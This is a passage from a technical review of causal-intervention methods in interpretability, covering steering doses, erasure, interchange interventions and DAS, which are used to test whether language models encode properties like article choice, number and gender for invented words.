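A model has to write the article before the word that determines it. In the translation prompt, the invented token already appears in the Chinese sentence, but in ordinary writing the model has to anticipate the next word. To test whether it does, Kim and Lee trained a linear map from the hidden state just before the article to the hidden state from which the model predicts the following word. In late layers, the map's top five predictions included the correct word about 90 per cent of the time, far more often than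 at randomly chosen positions.

Kim and Lee then used the map in reverse to find the direction in the earlier hidden state that corresponds to *d*. Setting the hidden state's component along this direction to the average for the other article switched the model's choice in 84 to 90 per cent of cases at the best layer. The rate was 86 per cent in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. These rates may be higher than in ordinary text, because Kim and Lee kept only examples where the model had already predicted both the article and the next word correctly.

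Kim and Lee repeated the experiment with invented tokens in four other languages, using a different model for each:

| Language | Forms | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|
| French | *le* or *la*, against *l'* | whether the next word begins with a vowel sound |
| Italian | *un* against *uno* | the consonants that begin the next word |
| Korean | *-eul* against *-reul* | whether the word ends in a consonant |
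| Turkish | *-de* or *-te*, against *-da* or *-ta* | whether the preceding vowel is a front or a back vowel |

In every language, the dose clearly shifted the model's top choice towards the expected form, so the English result is unlikely to depend on something peculiar to *a* and *an*.

### What the edit rules out

The tokens are new and all 30 versions of each differ only along *d*, so Kim and Lee's experiment is strong evidence that the models use *d* rather than a memorised article to make the choice.

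What *d* represents is less clear. The exceptions make spelling an unlikely explanation, although there are only 41 to 50 of them. A more serious problem is that Kim and Lee labelled words by article use, not pronunciation. They labelled *hour* as beginning with a vowel sound because it follows *an* in Wikipedia. The direction might therefore encode "this word takes *an*", which the model could have learned for each word separately without representing its sound. The exceptions can't rule this out, because *an hour* is common in training text too.

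Another of Kim and Lee's results fits this doubt. They put the same invented tokens into yes-or-no questions about whether a noun begins with a vowel or consonant sound, and changing the dose had a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers. Kim and Lee interpret this as a gap between the sound information a model uses when it writes and what it can report about sounds. That may be right, but a direction that encoded only the preferred article would probably give the same result.

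French allows a better test because a word's initial vowel sound can change several different words before it. *Le* becomes *l'*, *ce* becomes *cet*, and *ma* becomes *mon*. If a direction estimated only from *l'* also switched *ce* to *cet*, it would have to encode more than a preference for one article.

The invented language with four endings has the same problem. If the researcher estimates a direction for roundness from nouns whose endings the model has learned, the direction may encode "takes *-to*". The researcher could instead estimate it from ordinary English nouns such as *ball* and *plate*, which never have these endings. If moving the representation of *pelm* along that direction changes its ending, shape is a much better explanation than "takes *-to*".

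The edit also supplies the property, which a model handling new words by itself would have to infer. Kim and Lee gave each token its position along *d*, so the models didn't have to work out how an unfamiliar word sounds. Similarly, setting a pelm's shape to round tests whether shape decides the ending, but not whether the model can infer the shape from a sentence about the pelm rolling off a table. A model could do either without the other, so a claim about property-sensitive generalisation needs evidence for both.

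### Reading a dose curve

A dose curve plots the answer against the dose. To see what affects its shape, suppose that a model only ever writes *a* or *an* and that the log of their probability ratio rises steadily with the dose *t*, on Kim and Lee's scale from 0 to 1:

$$\log \frac{P(\textit{an})}{P(\textit{a})} = s\left(t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + b$$

The *slope* *s* measures how strongly the answer depends on the property, and *b* is the model's default preference, which is negative if it favours *a*. With *s* = 8, the score *P*(*an*) − *P*(*a*) would be:

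| Dose | No default (*b* = 0) | Default for *a* (*b* = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The *threshold* is the dose at which both articles are equally likely. The default raises it from 0.5 to 0.75 but leaves the slope unchanged. The default also produces the asymmetry that Kim and Lee found, with a stronger preference for *a* at a dose of 0 than for *an* at a dose of 1.

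Their base-rate explanation is therefore plausible, but the curve would look the same if *d* favoured one article at the midpoint between the two averages. One check is to measure the preference for *a* in a prompt that contains no information about the noun, and see whether it is large enough to explain the shift.

*Saturation* is the flattening at the ends of the curve. In the column without a default, raising the dose from 1 to 1.5 raises the score by only 0.04, because the score can't exceed 1. The log ratio doubles from 4 to 8 over the same range, so the dose is still having its full effect. A researcher who plots the log ratio as well as the probabilities won't mistake this ceiling for a loss of sensitivity.

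An average curve can also hide how individual items behave. If each of 500 tokens switches abruptly from *a* to *an*, but at a different dose, the average will rise gradually, so the researcher should plot some individual curves. A flat curve could mean that the model doesn't use the property, that the direction is wrong, or that the doses are too small to overcome a strong default.

What counts as a small dose depends on the model. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) added a tense direction to the hidden states of two models, which changed the tense of the sentences the models wrote. The Llama model needed a dose between 5 and 25, while the Qwen model needed between 100 and 250. Klerings and colleagues suggest that Qwen needed more because its hidden states are longer vectors, so a given change makes less difference to them.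 A scale based on the averages of real items, like Kim and Lee's, makes doses easier to compare between models.

Very large doses create a different problem. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which adding α times a direction changes each token's probability from *p*(*x*) to

$$P_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\alpha M(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{\alpha M(y)}}$$

where *M*(*x*) measures how strongly the direction favours token *x*. A token becomes more probable as long as its *M* is above the current average, weighted by probability. That average keeps rising with the dose, so most tokens eventually fall below it and become less probable again. Only the tokens with the highest *M* never decline.

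Suppose that a direction favours *-to* strongly (*M* = 2), *-su* weakly (*M* = 1) and *-ka* not at all (*M* = 0), and leave out *-mi*:

| Dose | *-ka* | *-su* | *-to* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2.25 | 33.9% | 32.2% | 33.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

As the dose increases, the probability of *-su* more than triples, then falls by over half. A researcher who recorded only *-su* might conclude that the direction promotes it, or that it doesn't, depending on the dose they chose. They should therefore plot the probabilities of all the answers.

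Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found this rise and fall in real language models, and the dose at the peak varied with the prompt. When they sampled whole responses, the share that expressed the intended quality mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but it sometimes departed from the curve when a punctuation mark became the most probable token and the text broke down.

They also proved that at extreme doses the output no longer depends on the prompt. Transformers rescale the hidden state before computing probabilities, so a very large added vector outweighs everything else in it. A flat stretch at the end of a curve may therefore mean that the model has stopped responding to the prompt. Kim and Lee's doses avoid most of this risk because they extend past each end by only half the gap between the averages.

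Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, at small doses, a well-trained model's average error in predicting text rises with the square of the dose. Halving a small dose therefore cuts the added error to about a quarter, which is a good reason to use the smallest dose that changes the answer.

### Properties with more than two values

The Turkish ending in Kim and Lee's experiment has four forms. The preceding vowel determines whether the ending has *e* or *a*, and the sound just before the ending determines whether it starts with *d* or *t*, so *at home* is *evde*, *at school* is *okulda* and *at the park* is *parkta*. Kim and Lee added the probabilities of *-de* and *-te*, and those of *-da* and *-ta*, so their result covers only the vowel. A model that always wrote *d* could do perfectly on this coarsened score. An edit that produces all four forms would also need a direction for the consonant.

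Shape has four values (flat, long, round and hollow) with no obvious order. A single direction can only arrange values along a line, which would suit small, medium and large better. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a subspace with one dimension fewer than the number of values. The averages for two values define a line, those for three define a plane, and those for the four shapes generally need three dimensions.

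Each value then needs a target point in place of a dose. Let $m_k$ be the average vector of known items with value *k*, and let *Q* be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector inside the shape subspace. The edit becomes

$$h' = h - Qh + Qm_k$$

With two values, this is the same as the earlier formula with α = $m_k$ · *d*. The researcher can get a dose curve between flat and long by moving the target in small steps from one average to the other.

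An average can be a poor target if no real item is close to it. Guerner and colleagues instead take the relevant component from many real contexts that have the desired value, insert each one into the new item's representation, and average the resulting probabilities. This is similar to an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the internal state on one input with the matching part from another.

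The results belong in a table of intended against obtained answers. Suppose a researcher takes 100 new nouns and sets each of them to all four shapes:

| Shape set to | *-ka* | *-mi* | *-to* | *-su* | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat | 93 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| long | 61 | 33 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| round | 2 | 0 | 94 | 2 | 2 |
| hollow | 3 | 1 | 48 | 41 | 7 |

The edit produces an ending from the right group 94 per cent of the time, but the right ending only 65 per cent of the time. Setting a noun to long usually gives *-ka*, the ending for flat things. The model may barely distinguish long from flat when it chooses an ending, or the target for long may be too close to the one for flat. Moving the target further in the same direction would help to decide between these explanations. If *-mi* then replaces *-ka*, the model does use the distinction, and the original edit was too weak.

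In Klerings and colleagues' experiment on English verbs, success varied considerably with the property and the task. They estimated a direction for each of three tenses and each of four aspects, such as the progressive in *she is driving*. When the models generated sentences freely, editing their representations with these directions produced the intended tense without breaking the text 94 per cent of the time in Llama and 96 per cent in Qwen. For aspect, the figures were 66 and 51 per cent.

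Success was much lower when the prompt required a particular form, such as when the model had to repeat a sentence exactly. The best result on such tasks was 73 per cent, for tense in Qwen, and the worst was 18 per cent, for aspect. An edit to round may likewise fail for a new noun whose sentence clearly implies that it is flat. A sensible experiment would therefore start with sentences that don't indicate shape, then measure how large a dose is needed to override a clear description.

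Klerings and colleagues also found that subtracting a full dose of the old tense or aspect usually made the edit less successful than adding the new one alone. Subtracting only the amount of the old value that was present mostly avoided this loss. The formula for shape also removes only what was present, because *Qh* is exactly the noun's shape component before the edit.

### Erasing the property or setting it

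Erasure removes the property's component without replacing it, which tests whether the model needs that component. Setting the component to a particular value tests whether it determines which answer the model gives.

Erasing the component along *d* can push the property towards one class instead of making it neutral. In the two-dimensional example, erasure leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a value of 0 along *d*. Consonants average 2 and vowels average 4, so the edited word has an unusually strong consonant value, more extreme than a typical consonant's. Setting α to the midpoint, 3, would come closer to removing the distinction.

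Erasure can also leave a model's score on the most common answer nearly unchanged. If a model loses all information about shape and defaults to *-ka*, it will still be right about every flat noun. Guerner and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they erased the difference between singular and plural verbs in GPT-2 and Llama 2, with accuracy falling for plural verbs, the less common kind.

Their 2023 paper mainly addresses how to tell whether erasure has worked. The usual check is whether the property can still be recovered from what remains. They show why this check can fail with an imaginary language in which *go* occurs 70 per cent of the time and is always singular, while *walk* is always plural. Even if an edit removes grammatical number perfectly, the verb's identity still reveals it. All 0.88 bits of information about number remain, and they can be removed only by erasing the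 verb's identity as well.

To break the correlation before measuring, they combine the number component of one context with the remaining components of another, independently chosen context. They then calculate how much information each part contains about the number of the verb that the model predicts. On this measure, erasure removed 76 to 78 per cent of the information about number in the two English models, but only 57 per cent of the information about grammatical gender in a French version of GPT-2.

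Guerner and colleagues then set the value instead of erasing it. They counted an edit as successful if the model preferred the verb form with the new number, such as *walk* over *walks*. Edits succeeded almost as often as the unedited models had chosen the correct form. Changing a single direction was enough to control the verb, even though erasing it had left over a fifth of the information in place. A direction can therefore control an answer without containing everything the model represents about the property.

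Setting the gender mostly failed in the French model. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to the model being smaller than the English ones and trained on less data. The failure doesn't show that the model ignores gender, because the estimated gender direction also did badly in the erasure test. A failed edit is evidence that a model doesn't use a property only if there is independent evidence that the direction represents the property well.

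One response is to stop estimating a direction from labelled items. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, point out that the boundary a classifier learns may not match the way the model uses the property. Their method moves the hidden state in the direction that most increases the score of the desired answer relative to the current one. To change *is* to *are* at the last layer, it adds a multiple of the model's output vector for *are* minus its output vector for *is*.

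Estimating the direction from the endings makes the edit effective, but the result is weak evidence that the model follows the property. A large enough edit that adds the output vector for *-to* and subtracts the one for *-ka* will produce *-to* in any model, including the constant model, which ignores shape. The constant model would not respond this way to a direction that encodes only shape, so the researcher should estimate the direction without using the endings.

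## Swapping internal states between known and new items

A researcher who sets a new noun's shape by formula has to choose how far to move its representation. Copying the value from another noun avoids that choice. Suppose the model already knows *dorn*, which is long, and *pelb*, which is flat. The researcher replaces the part of the internal state that holds the shape of *dorn* with the same part from *pelb*, then checks whether the ending changes from *-mi* to *-ka*. This is called an interchange intervention, and the main difficulty is finding which part of the state to swap.

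### One swap, step by step

The *base* is the input whose answer the researcher wants to change, and the *source* is the input that supplies the new value. The researcher runs the model on the source and records part of the model's hidden state. They then run the model on the base, overwrite the matching part with the recorded values, and read the answer after the remaining layers have run.

To know what the answer should be, the researcher needs a causal model of the task. In the causal model for the invented language, the noun and its sentence determine a shape, and the shape determines the ending. Replacing the shape of *dorn* with that of *pelb* in this model changes the ending to *-ka*. The swap in the language model succeeds if it produces the same ending.

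Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that has only two hidden values. Its inputs are each 0 or 1, and it answers "true" if its output *o* is positive, which happens only when both inputs are 1:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2 \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

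The causal model stores the two inputs separately and then checks that both are 1. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If we copy the first stored input from the source, the causal model has two 1s and returns "true". The obvious counterpart in the network is to copy $h_1$, which is 0.60 for the source. The base keeps its own $h_2$ of 0.94, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network returns "false".

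Swapping $h_1$ failed because each hidden value mixes both inputs. The network still stores the inputs separately, since the combination $0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2$ equals the first input and $-0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2$ equals the second. If we swap the first combination instead of $h_1$, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28. The output is then 0.08, and the network answers "true", as the causal model predicts.

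### Learning what to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds suitable axes automatically. It learns a rotation *R* of the hidden state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back:

$$h' = R^{-1}\left(P_{\text{rest}}\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_{\text{prop}}\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\right)$$

Here $P_{\text{prop}}$ keeps only the coordinates assigned to the property, and $P_{\text{rest}}$ keeps only the others. Training adjusts *R* to make the causal model's answer, *y*\*, as probable as possible after the swap:

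$$\min_R \; -\sum_{\text{base, source}} \log p\left(y^* \mid h'\right)$$

The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher then tries the swap on other pairs of inputs and calculates the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the language model and the causal model give the same output.

If the property has only one coordinate, along a direction *d* of length 1, the swap becomes

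$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left(h_{\text{source}} \cdot d - h_{\text{base}} \cdot d\right)d$$

This is the same edit as setting one component by hand, except that the source supplies the dose and training supplies the direction.

DAS can only test a causal model that someone has proposed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) places it among the methods that start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. A high score therefore does not rule out another algorithm that fits as well, and Geiger and colleagues found an example of this.

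Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, with the objects matching in both pairs or in neither. The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "false" for A, B, C, C. Distributed alignment search (DAS) reached an interchange accuracy of up to 100 per cent with a causal model that first decides whether each pair is equal, compared with at most 73 per cent for swaps of whole neurons. The researchers then looked for the identity of the first object in the part that encoded "the left pair is equal". They got 50 to 51 per cent, which is chance, so this part seems to encode equality itself.

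Their other experiment tested BERT on sentence pairs that differ in one word. *A man is talking to someone in a taxi* entails the same sentence with *car*, because a taxi is a kind of car. DAS again reached 100 per cent, for a variable that records whether one word entails the other. But when Geiger and colleagues searched inside the part of the state that DAS had matched to this variable, they recovered the identity of the first word with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. They concluded that this part held the identities of the two words, not the relation between them.

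The difference matters for new items because a model that stores two identities could look up the relation for known words but have nothing to look up for a new word. Both models would pass the swaps on known words, so the researcher has to include new words as well.

### How far the answer moved

Interchange accuracy only records whether the answer was right. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use a graded measure, the *log odds-ratio*, which compares the probabilities of the base answer $y_b$ and the source answer $y_s$ before and after the swap:

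$$\log\left(\frac{p_{\text{before}}(y_b)}{p_{\text{before}}(y_s)} \times \frac{p_{\text{after}}(y_s)}{p_{\text{after}}(y_b)}\right)$$

One of their bases is *The author near the senators*, which calls for *is*, and its source is *The authors near the senators*, which calls for *are*. Suppose that the model gives *is* a probability of 60 per cent and *are* 5 per cent before the swap, and that the figures afterwards are 10 and 40 per cent. The log odds-ratio is

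$$\log\left(\frac{0.60}{0.05} \times \frac{0.40}{0.10}\right) = \log 48 \approx 3.9$$

A swap with no effect scores 0, but a swap can score above 0 without changing the answer. If the probabilities after the swap were 30 per cent for *is* and 10 per cent for *are*, the log odds-ratio would be about 1.4, but the model would still write *is*. In this example, *are* becomes the more probable verb only when the score exceeds log 12, or about 2.5.

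Arora and colleagues used the measure to compare ways of finding a direction across 29 grammatical tasks. In a model with a billion parameters, DAS averaged 10.7, a linear probe 3.7 and a random direction 0.03. DAS has an advantage because it trains directly on the effect of the swap, but it can also fit arbitrary mappings.

### Finding the mechanism before adding the words

In the most convincing test of new items, researchers estimate the direction in the model's internal states that controls its answers on known items, fix that direction, and only then add the new items. The direction can't fit accidental features of the new words, because those words didn't exist when the researchers estimated it. If it still controls the answer, the model is probably handling the new words in the same way as the old ones.

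Studdiford and Misra did this for grammatical number in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*. They used two Qwen models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, that accept images and text. They added one token for the singular *wug* and another for the plural *wugs*, so the models couldn't use the *-s* to recognise the plural, and trained only these tokens' embeddings. The embeddings started as random noise around the average embedding of 28 singular nouns and their plurals, so they didn't favour either number.

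In the text condition, the training sentences showed whether a word was singular or plural, as in *The wug shook its tail* and *The wugs shook their tails*. In the image condition, both words appeared in the same captions, such as *Look at the wug* and *Look at the wugs*, and only the picture showed whether there was one creature or two. Each word had 15 training examples. The image condition rules out the possibility that a model learned to put *are* after a word simply because it had seen the word near other plural forms.

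The test measured whether the models preferred the right verb, as in *The tiny wug jumps*. Up to three distracting nouns, all of the opposite grammatical number to the subject, came between the subject and the verb. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get every sentence with a distracting noun wrong. Over 50 random starts, both models scored above chance in both conditions, however many distracting nouns there were. They did worse than on real nouns, and their accuracy fell as distracting nouns were added. The smaller model averaged 74.4 per cent after learning from images, 67.4 per cent with pictures of a different creature, and 69.5 per cent with plain pink blobs.

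Training also moved the new embeddings towards those of real nouns with the same grammatical number. Training with images moved *wug* 0.164 towards the singular and *wugs* 0.118 towards the plural, measured along the line between the average embeddings of singular and plural nouns. Training with text moved them only 0.088 and 0.051.

Before they added the new words, Studdiford and Misra had looked for the number mechanism in sentences with real nouns, using four methods:

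| Method | What it looks for | How it changes a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | a direction that makes swaps produce the other verb | copies the value along it from the matching sentence |
| Difference in means | the average plural state minus the average singular state | adds or subtracts a fixed amount of it |
| Linear probe | the weights of a classifier for number | adds or subtracts a fixed amount of them |
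| Attribution patching | the individual activations with the largest estimated effect on the verb | copies them from the matching sentence |

They chose the layer that worked best for real nouns, then replaced the subjects of the test sentences with *wug* and *wugs*. The average log odds-ratios were generally above zero for all four methods, whether the words came from text or images.

The results from DAS and attribution patching are more informative than those from difference in means and the linear probe. Difference in means and the linear probe add a fixed amount, whatever the subject is, so they could push the model from *is* to *are* even after a token it had learned nothing about. DAS and attribution patching copy values from a sentence that contains the other new word. If the model treated *wug* and *wugs* alike, the two sentences would have the same values and the swap would do nothing.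 A positive score for these two methods therefore shows that the new words themselves set the values that control the verb.

The strength of the evidence also depends on where the swap is made. Studdiford and Misra made their layer-by-layer changes at the last token before the verb. In the final layers, the state there may contain little more than the model's predicted verb, so a swap could succeed without changing a more general representation of number. Success at an earlier layer, or at the noun itself, would be better evidence that new and known nouns share such a representation.

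A researcher can also swap internal states between a known item and a new one. Copying the shape part of *pelb* into a new noun tests whether shape decides the new noun's ending. Copying from a new noun into a known one tests whether the model has worked out the new noun's shape. For example, a sentence might describe a pelm sliding under a door. If copying the shape part of *pelm* into *dorn* then changes the ending of *dorn* from *-mi* to *-ka*, the model must have inferred that a pelm is flat and stored this where it stores the shapes of known nouns.

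### Text and images compared

Studdiford and Misra also tested whether the interventions worked equally well on words learned from text and from images. They fitted a regression to the average log odds-ratios from both models, all tested layers and the three layer-by-layer methods. Each distracting noun lowered the log odds-ratio by 0.875. For DAS in the smaller model, that takes it from about 4.3 with no distracting nouns to 1.6 with three. Learning from images instead of text lowered it by only 0.068, with a standard error of 0.149 and a *p*-value of 0.65. They conclude that the models treat both kinds of word the same way.

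A *p*-value of 0.65 means that the data are unsurprising if there is no difference. They may be equally unsurprising if there is a small one, so we need the range of differences that fit the data. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly

$$-0.068 \pm 1.96 \times 0.149 = -0.36 \text{ to } 0.22$$

Learning from images could therefore weaken the effect by up to 0.36 or strengthen it by up to 0.22. Both changes are small compared with 4.3, so a large overall difference is unlikely. To claim that the two conditions are equivalent, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a difference to ignore. The conditions would be equivalent with a limit of 0.5, but not with a limit of 0.2.

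The interval may also be too narrow. The regression used averages for combinations of model, method, layer and number of distracting nouns, so its standard error gives little indication of how the result would vary with other new words. A single average can also hide differences that go in opposite directions or appear only in particular cases. When Studdiford and Misra repeated the analysis with four more pairs of embeddings, attribution patching, which the regression didn't include, worked less well for words learned from images if there was at least one distracting noun.

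### Category membership and similarity

A swap can also show that part of the state carries a rival cue along with the property. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The nouns are familiar and the attribute is new. The answer should be yes because a robin is a kind of bird, but a model could also answer yes because robins are similar to birds in general.

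To separate the two, they paired each of 44 categories with its members and with an equal number of non-members, half of them similar to the category and half not. They measured similarity in two ways, from word embeddings and from people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. Here are the answers of Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the four models, about garden tools, with similarity from people's judgements:

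| If garden tools are daxable, are these? | Garden tool? | Similarity | Probability of "yes" against "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| shovels | yes | 0.83 | 99% |
| hoses | yes | 0.72 | 76% |
| spears | no | 0.81 | 55% |
| ham | no | 0.13 | 1% |

Category membership and similarity both clearly matter in this example, as they did overall. In 79 to 90 per cent of cases, the four models gave the answer that category membership predicts. Their preference for "yes" also correlated with similarity, at 0.26 to 0.42 when similarity was measured from word embeddings and 0.59 to 0.68 when it was measured from people's judgements.

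Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for a variable that records whether the second noun is a kind of the first, using a version of DAS from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many coordinates to swap. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral, the swap worked best at the last token of the second noun, in the middle layers. They trained the swap on a balanced set of pairs, then tested it on similar non-members and dissimilar members, where membership and similarity give opposite answers. When similarity was based on people's judgements, the highest interchange accuracies fell from 80–85 per cent on the balanced set to 63–67 per cent on these harder pairs. With the other measure, they fell from 86–90 to 81–85 per cent.

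Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are entangled in the part of the state that decides the answer. The fall in interchange accuracy fits this conclusion, but some of it may occur because the language models make more mistakes on the harder pairs even without a swap. A swap is unlikely to match the causal model much more often than the unedited language model does. On the balanced pairs, interchange accuracy was within four points of the unedited model's accuracy for every model. A fair comparison would set interchange accuracy on the harder pairs against the unedited model's accuracy on the same pairs.

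They also trained DAS only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so that either membership or similarity could explain every answer. Accuracy on the harder pairs then dropped substantially, in every model and at every position. A researcher therefore has to separate the intended property from other properties that could explain the answers, both in the pairs used to train the swap and in those used to test it.

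Rodriguez and colleagues took swaps that had correctly changed "no" to "yes" and applied them with the two nouns in the opposite order. A variable for "is a kind of" should no longer produce "yes", because robins being daxable doesn't mean that all birds are. Swaps at the last token of the second noun still produced "yes" 7 to 8 per cent of the time in Gemma-2-9B, but 71 to 77 per cent in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-2-2B, the swapped part seems to record that the nouns are related, but not which is the kind and which the category. A different prompt lowered the smaller model's figures to 22 and 27 per cent, so this may not be a fixed feature of the model.

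### A table of swaps

A single interchange accuracy mixes swaps that should change the answer with swaps that shouldn't. If the researcher picks base and source at random and the property has two equally common values, the base and source will have the same value in about half the pairs. A swap that did nothing would then score about 50 per cent.

Four shapes give 16 combinations of original and inserted shape, and each should have its own table cell. The researcher can record in each cell how often the model changed its answer and how often it gave the ending predicted for the inserted shape. A swap that only damages the state might make the model change its answer every time but choose at random among the other three endings, so it would give the predicted one only a third of the time.

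Consider the two-group model, which chooses between the two endings in a group by some incidental feature of the noun. Suppose that half the nouns go each way and that the swap doesn't affect this feature. Each cell shows the percentage that left the old answer, then the percentage that reached the predicted one:

| Original shape | Flat inserted | Long inserted | Round inserted | Hollow inserted |
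|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| long | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| round | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 |
| hollow | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 |

For the four-shape model, the diagonal cells would be 0 / 100 and all the others 100 / 100. The diagonal is a useful control because inserting one flat noun's shape into another flat noun should change nothing.

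The two-group model passes every swap between groups if the researcher accepts either ending from the right group. Within a group, it is at chance. It gives *-mi* after half the swaps from flat to long, but these swaps never change its answer, so those nouns already had *-mi* beforehand. Researchers often keep only the nouns that a model got right before the swap. In that case every flat noun starts with *-ka* and keeps it, so the share that ends with *-mi* is 0 instead of 50 per cent. The report of a swap experiment should therefore say how the researchers selected the items.

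The average log odds-ratio can hide the same failure. Suppose that the two-group model gives each ending in the right group 48 per cent and each of the others 2 per cent. A swap from flat to round scores

$$\log\left(\frac{0.48}{0.02} \times \frac{0.48}{0.02}\right) \approx 6.4$$

even though *-to* is no more probable than *-su* afterwards. A swap from flat to long scores 0. Of the 12 swaps between different shapes, 8 cross between groups, so the average is about 4.2. This looks like a success, although the model can't tell flat from long.

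Swaps that use a known noun as the source can mislead. The two-group model may have memorised that *dorn* takes *-mi*, and a swap that copies too much of the state will copy the memorised ending along with the group. The new noun will then take *-mi* for a reason unrelated to shape. Swaps between two new nouns avoid this problem because the model has no memorised ending for either.

### What spreads between German articles

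The German word for *the* depends on the gender of the noun and on its grammatical case, which marks its role in the sentence. In the singular, there are 12 combinations but only six forms:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine | *der* | *den* | *dem* | *des* |
| neuter | *das* | *das* | *dem* | *des* |
| feminine | *die* | *die* | *der* | *der* |

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, used this overlap to test whether models follow the rule or have memorised which article goes with which context. Their method changes the model's weights instead of its hidden state. For a sentence with a masked article, they calculated the weight changes that would favour the correct article and those that would favour a chosen wrong one. They used the difference between the two to learn a single direction of weight change for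 each pair of cells, such as from masculine *der* to feminine *die* in the nominative.

They then applied a small amount of this change and measured its effect on every cell. A change that turns masculine into feminine might affect only the nominative, or it might also turn *dem* into *der* in the dative. Either result would fit a rule. But the change should not make *die* more likely in the feminine dative, where the noun is already feminine and *der* is correct. If it does, the change is acting on the word *der* rather than on gender.

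The changes did spread to combinations of gender and case where the rule gives no reason for a change. In GermanBERT, one of six models, a change learned between the feminine genitive (*der*) and accusative (*die*) raised the probability of *die* by 1.85 percentage points in the genitive. It also raised it by 1.40 points in the feminine dative and 0.66 points in the masculine nominative, two such combinations. The spread was uneven. A change from *der* to *des* learned in the genitive had an effect of 3.70 points on the feminine genitive, but only 0.25 on the masculine nominative and 0.08 on the feminine dative.

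Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights that each change affected most. Among changes between the same two articles, the highest overlap averaged 75 to 90 per cent, depending on the articles. Among changes with no articles in common, it averaged 39 per cent. They conclude that the models are unlikely to use purely rule-based encoding and that memorisation plays at least some part.

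Insofar as the evidence for memorisation rests on this spread, it seems weak to me, because a model that follows the rule perfectly could produce the same spread. Such a model might work out gender and case first, then convert the result into one of six words. All three cells with *der* would share the last step, since they lead to the same token. Changing the weights to make *der* less likely and *die* more likely at that step would affect all three cells, and the changes would also involve many of the same weights.

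The training procedure doesn't rule this out. Drechsel and colleagues included sentences from the other ten cells as examples that call for no change, which trains the method to detect when a sentence is irrelevant to the pair of articles. But they then apply the learned change to the weights for every sentence, and nothing in the training penalises side effects on the other cells.

The effects were also small, mostly below one percentage point, because Drechsel and colleagues kept only changes that preserved at least 99 per cent of the model's general language score. The largest model, a Llama with 3.2 billion parameters, didn't show the clearest departures from the rule, which they suggest may mean that larger models memorise less. Their results show that these changes aren't confined to one combination of gender and case, but they don't establish whether the model stores articles noun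 by noun.

New nouns would test that more directly. If a model meets an invented noun only as *der Wug* in the nominative, it can infer that the noun is masculine and takes *dem* in the dative. A model that had only memorised articles for known nouns would have no basis for choosing *dem*. An interchange intervention could then replace the model's representation of the noun's gender with that of a feminine noun. Under the rule, *der* should become *die* in the nominative, and *dem* should become *der* in the dative. The same swap would make *der* less likely in the nominative and more likely in the dative, which a simple shift from *der* to *die* can't do.

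## Checking that the intervention changed only what it should

Suppose a researcher copies the shape part of *pelb*, a known flat noun, into *dorv*, a new round one, and the ending changes from *-to* to *-ka*. The shape rule predicts this change, but the researcher still has to check the edit itself, because it could have produced *-ka* in other ways. It may have copied the memorised ending of *pelb* along with its shape. It may have damaged the state, so that the model fell back on its most common ending. Or it may have changed the answer through a route the model never uses on ordinary text.

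### Completeness and selectivity

An edit is *complete* if it changes the target property fully, and *selective* if it leaves everything else alone. In *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) score both using an *oracle probe*, the most accurate classifier they can train to read a property from the hidden state. They train this probe on different sentences from those used to build the edit.

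Let $\hat{P}$ be the probabilities that the probe gives to the property's *k* values after the edit, and $P^*$ the probabilities that a perfect edit would produce. If the edit sets the property, $P^*$ gives the new value a probability of 1. If the edit erases the property, $P^*$ gives all *k* values the same probability. Completeness is then

$$c_{\text{set}} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*) \qquad\qquad c_{\text{erase}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

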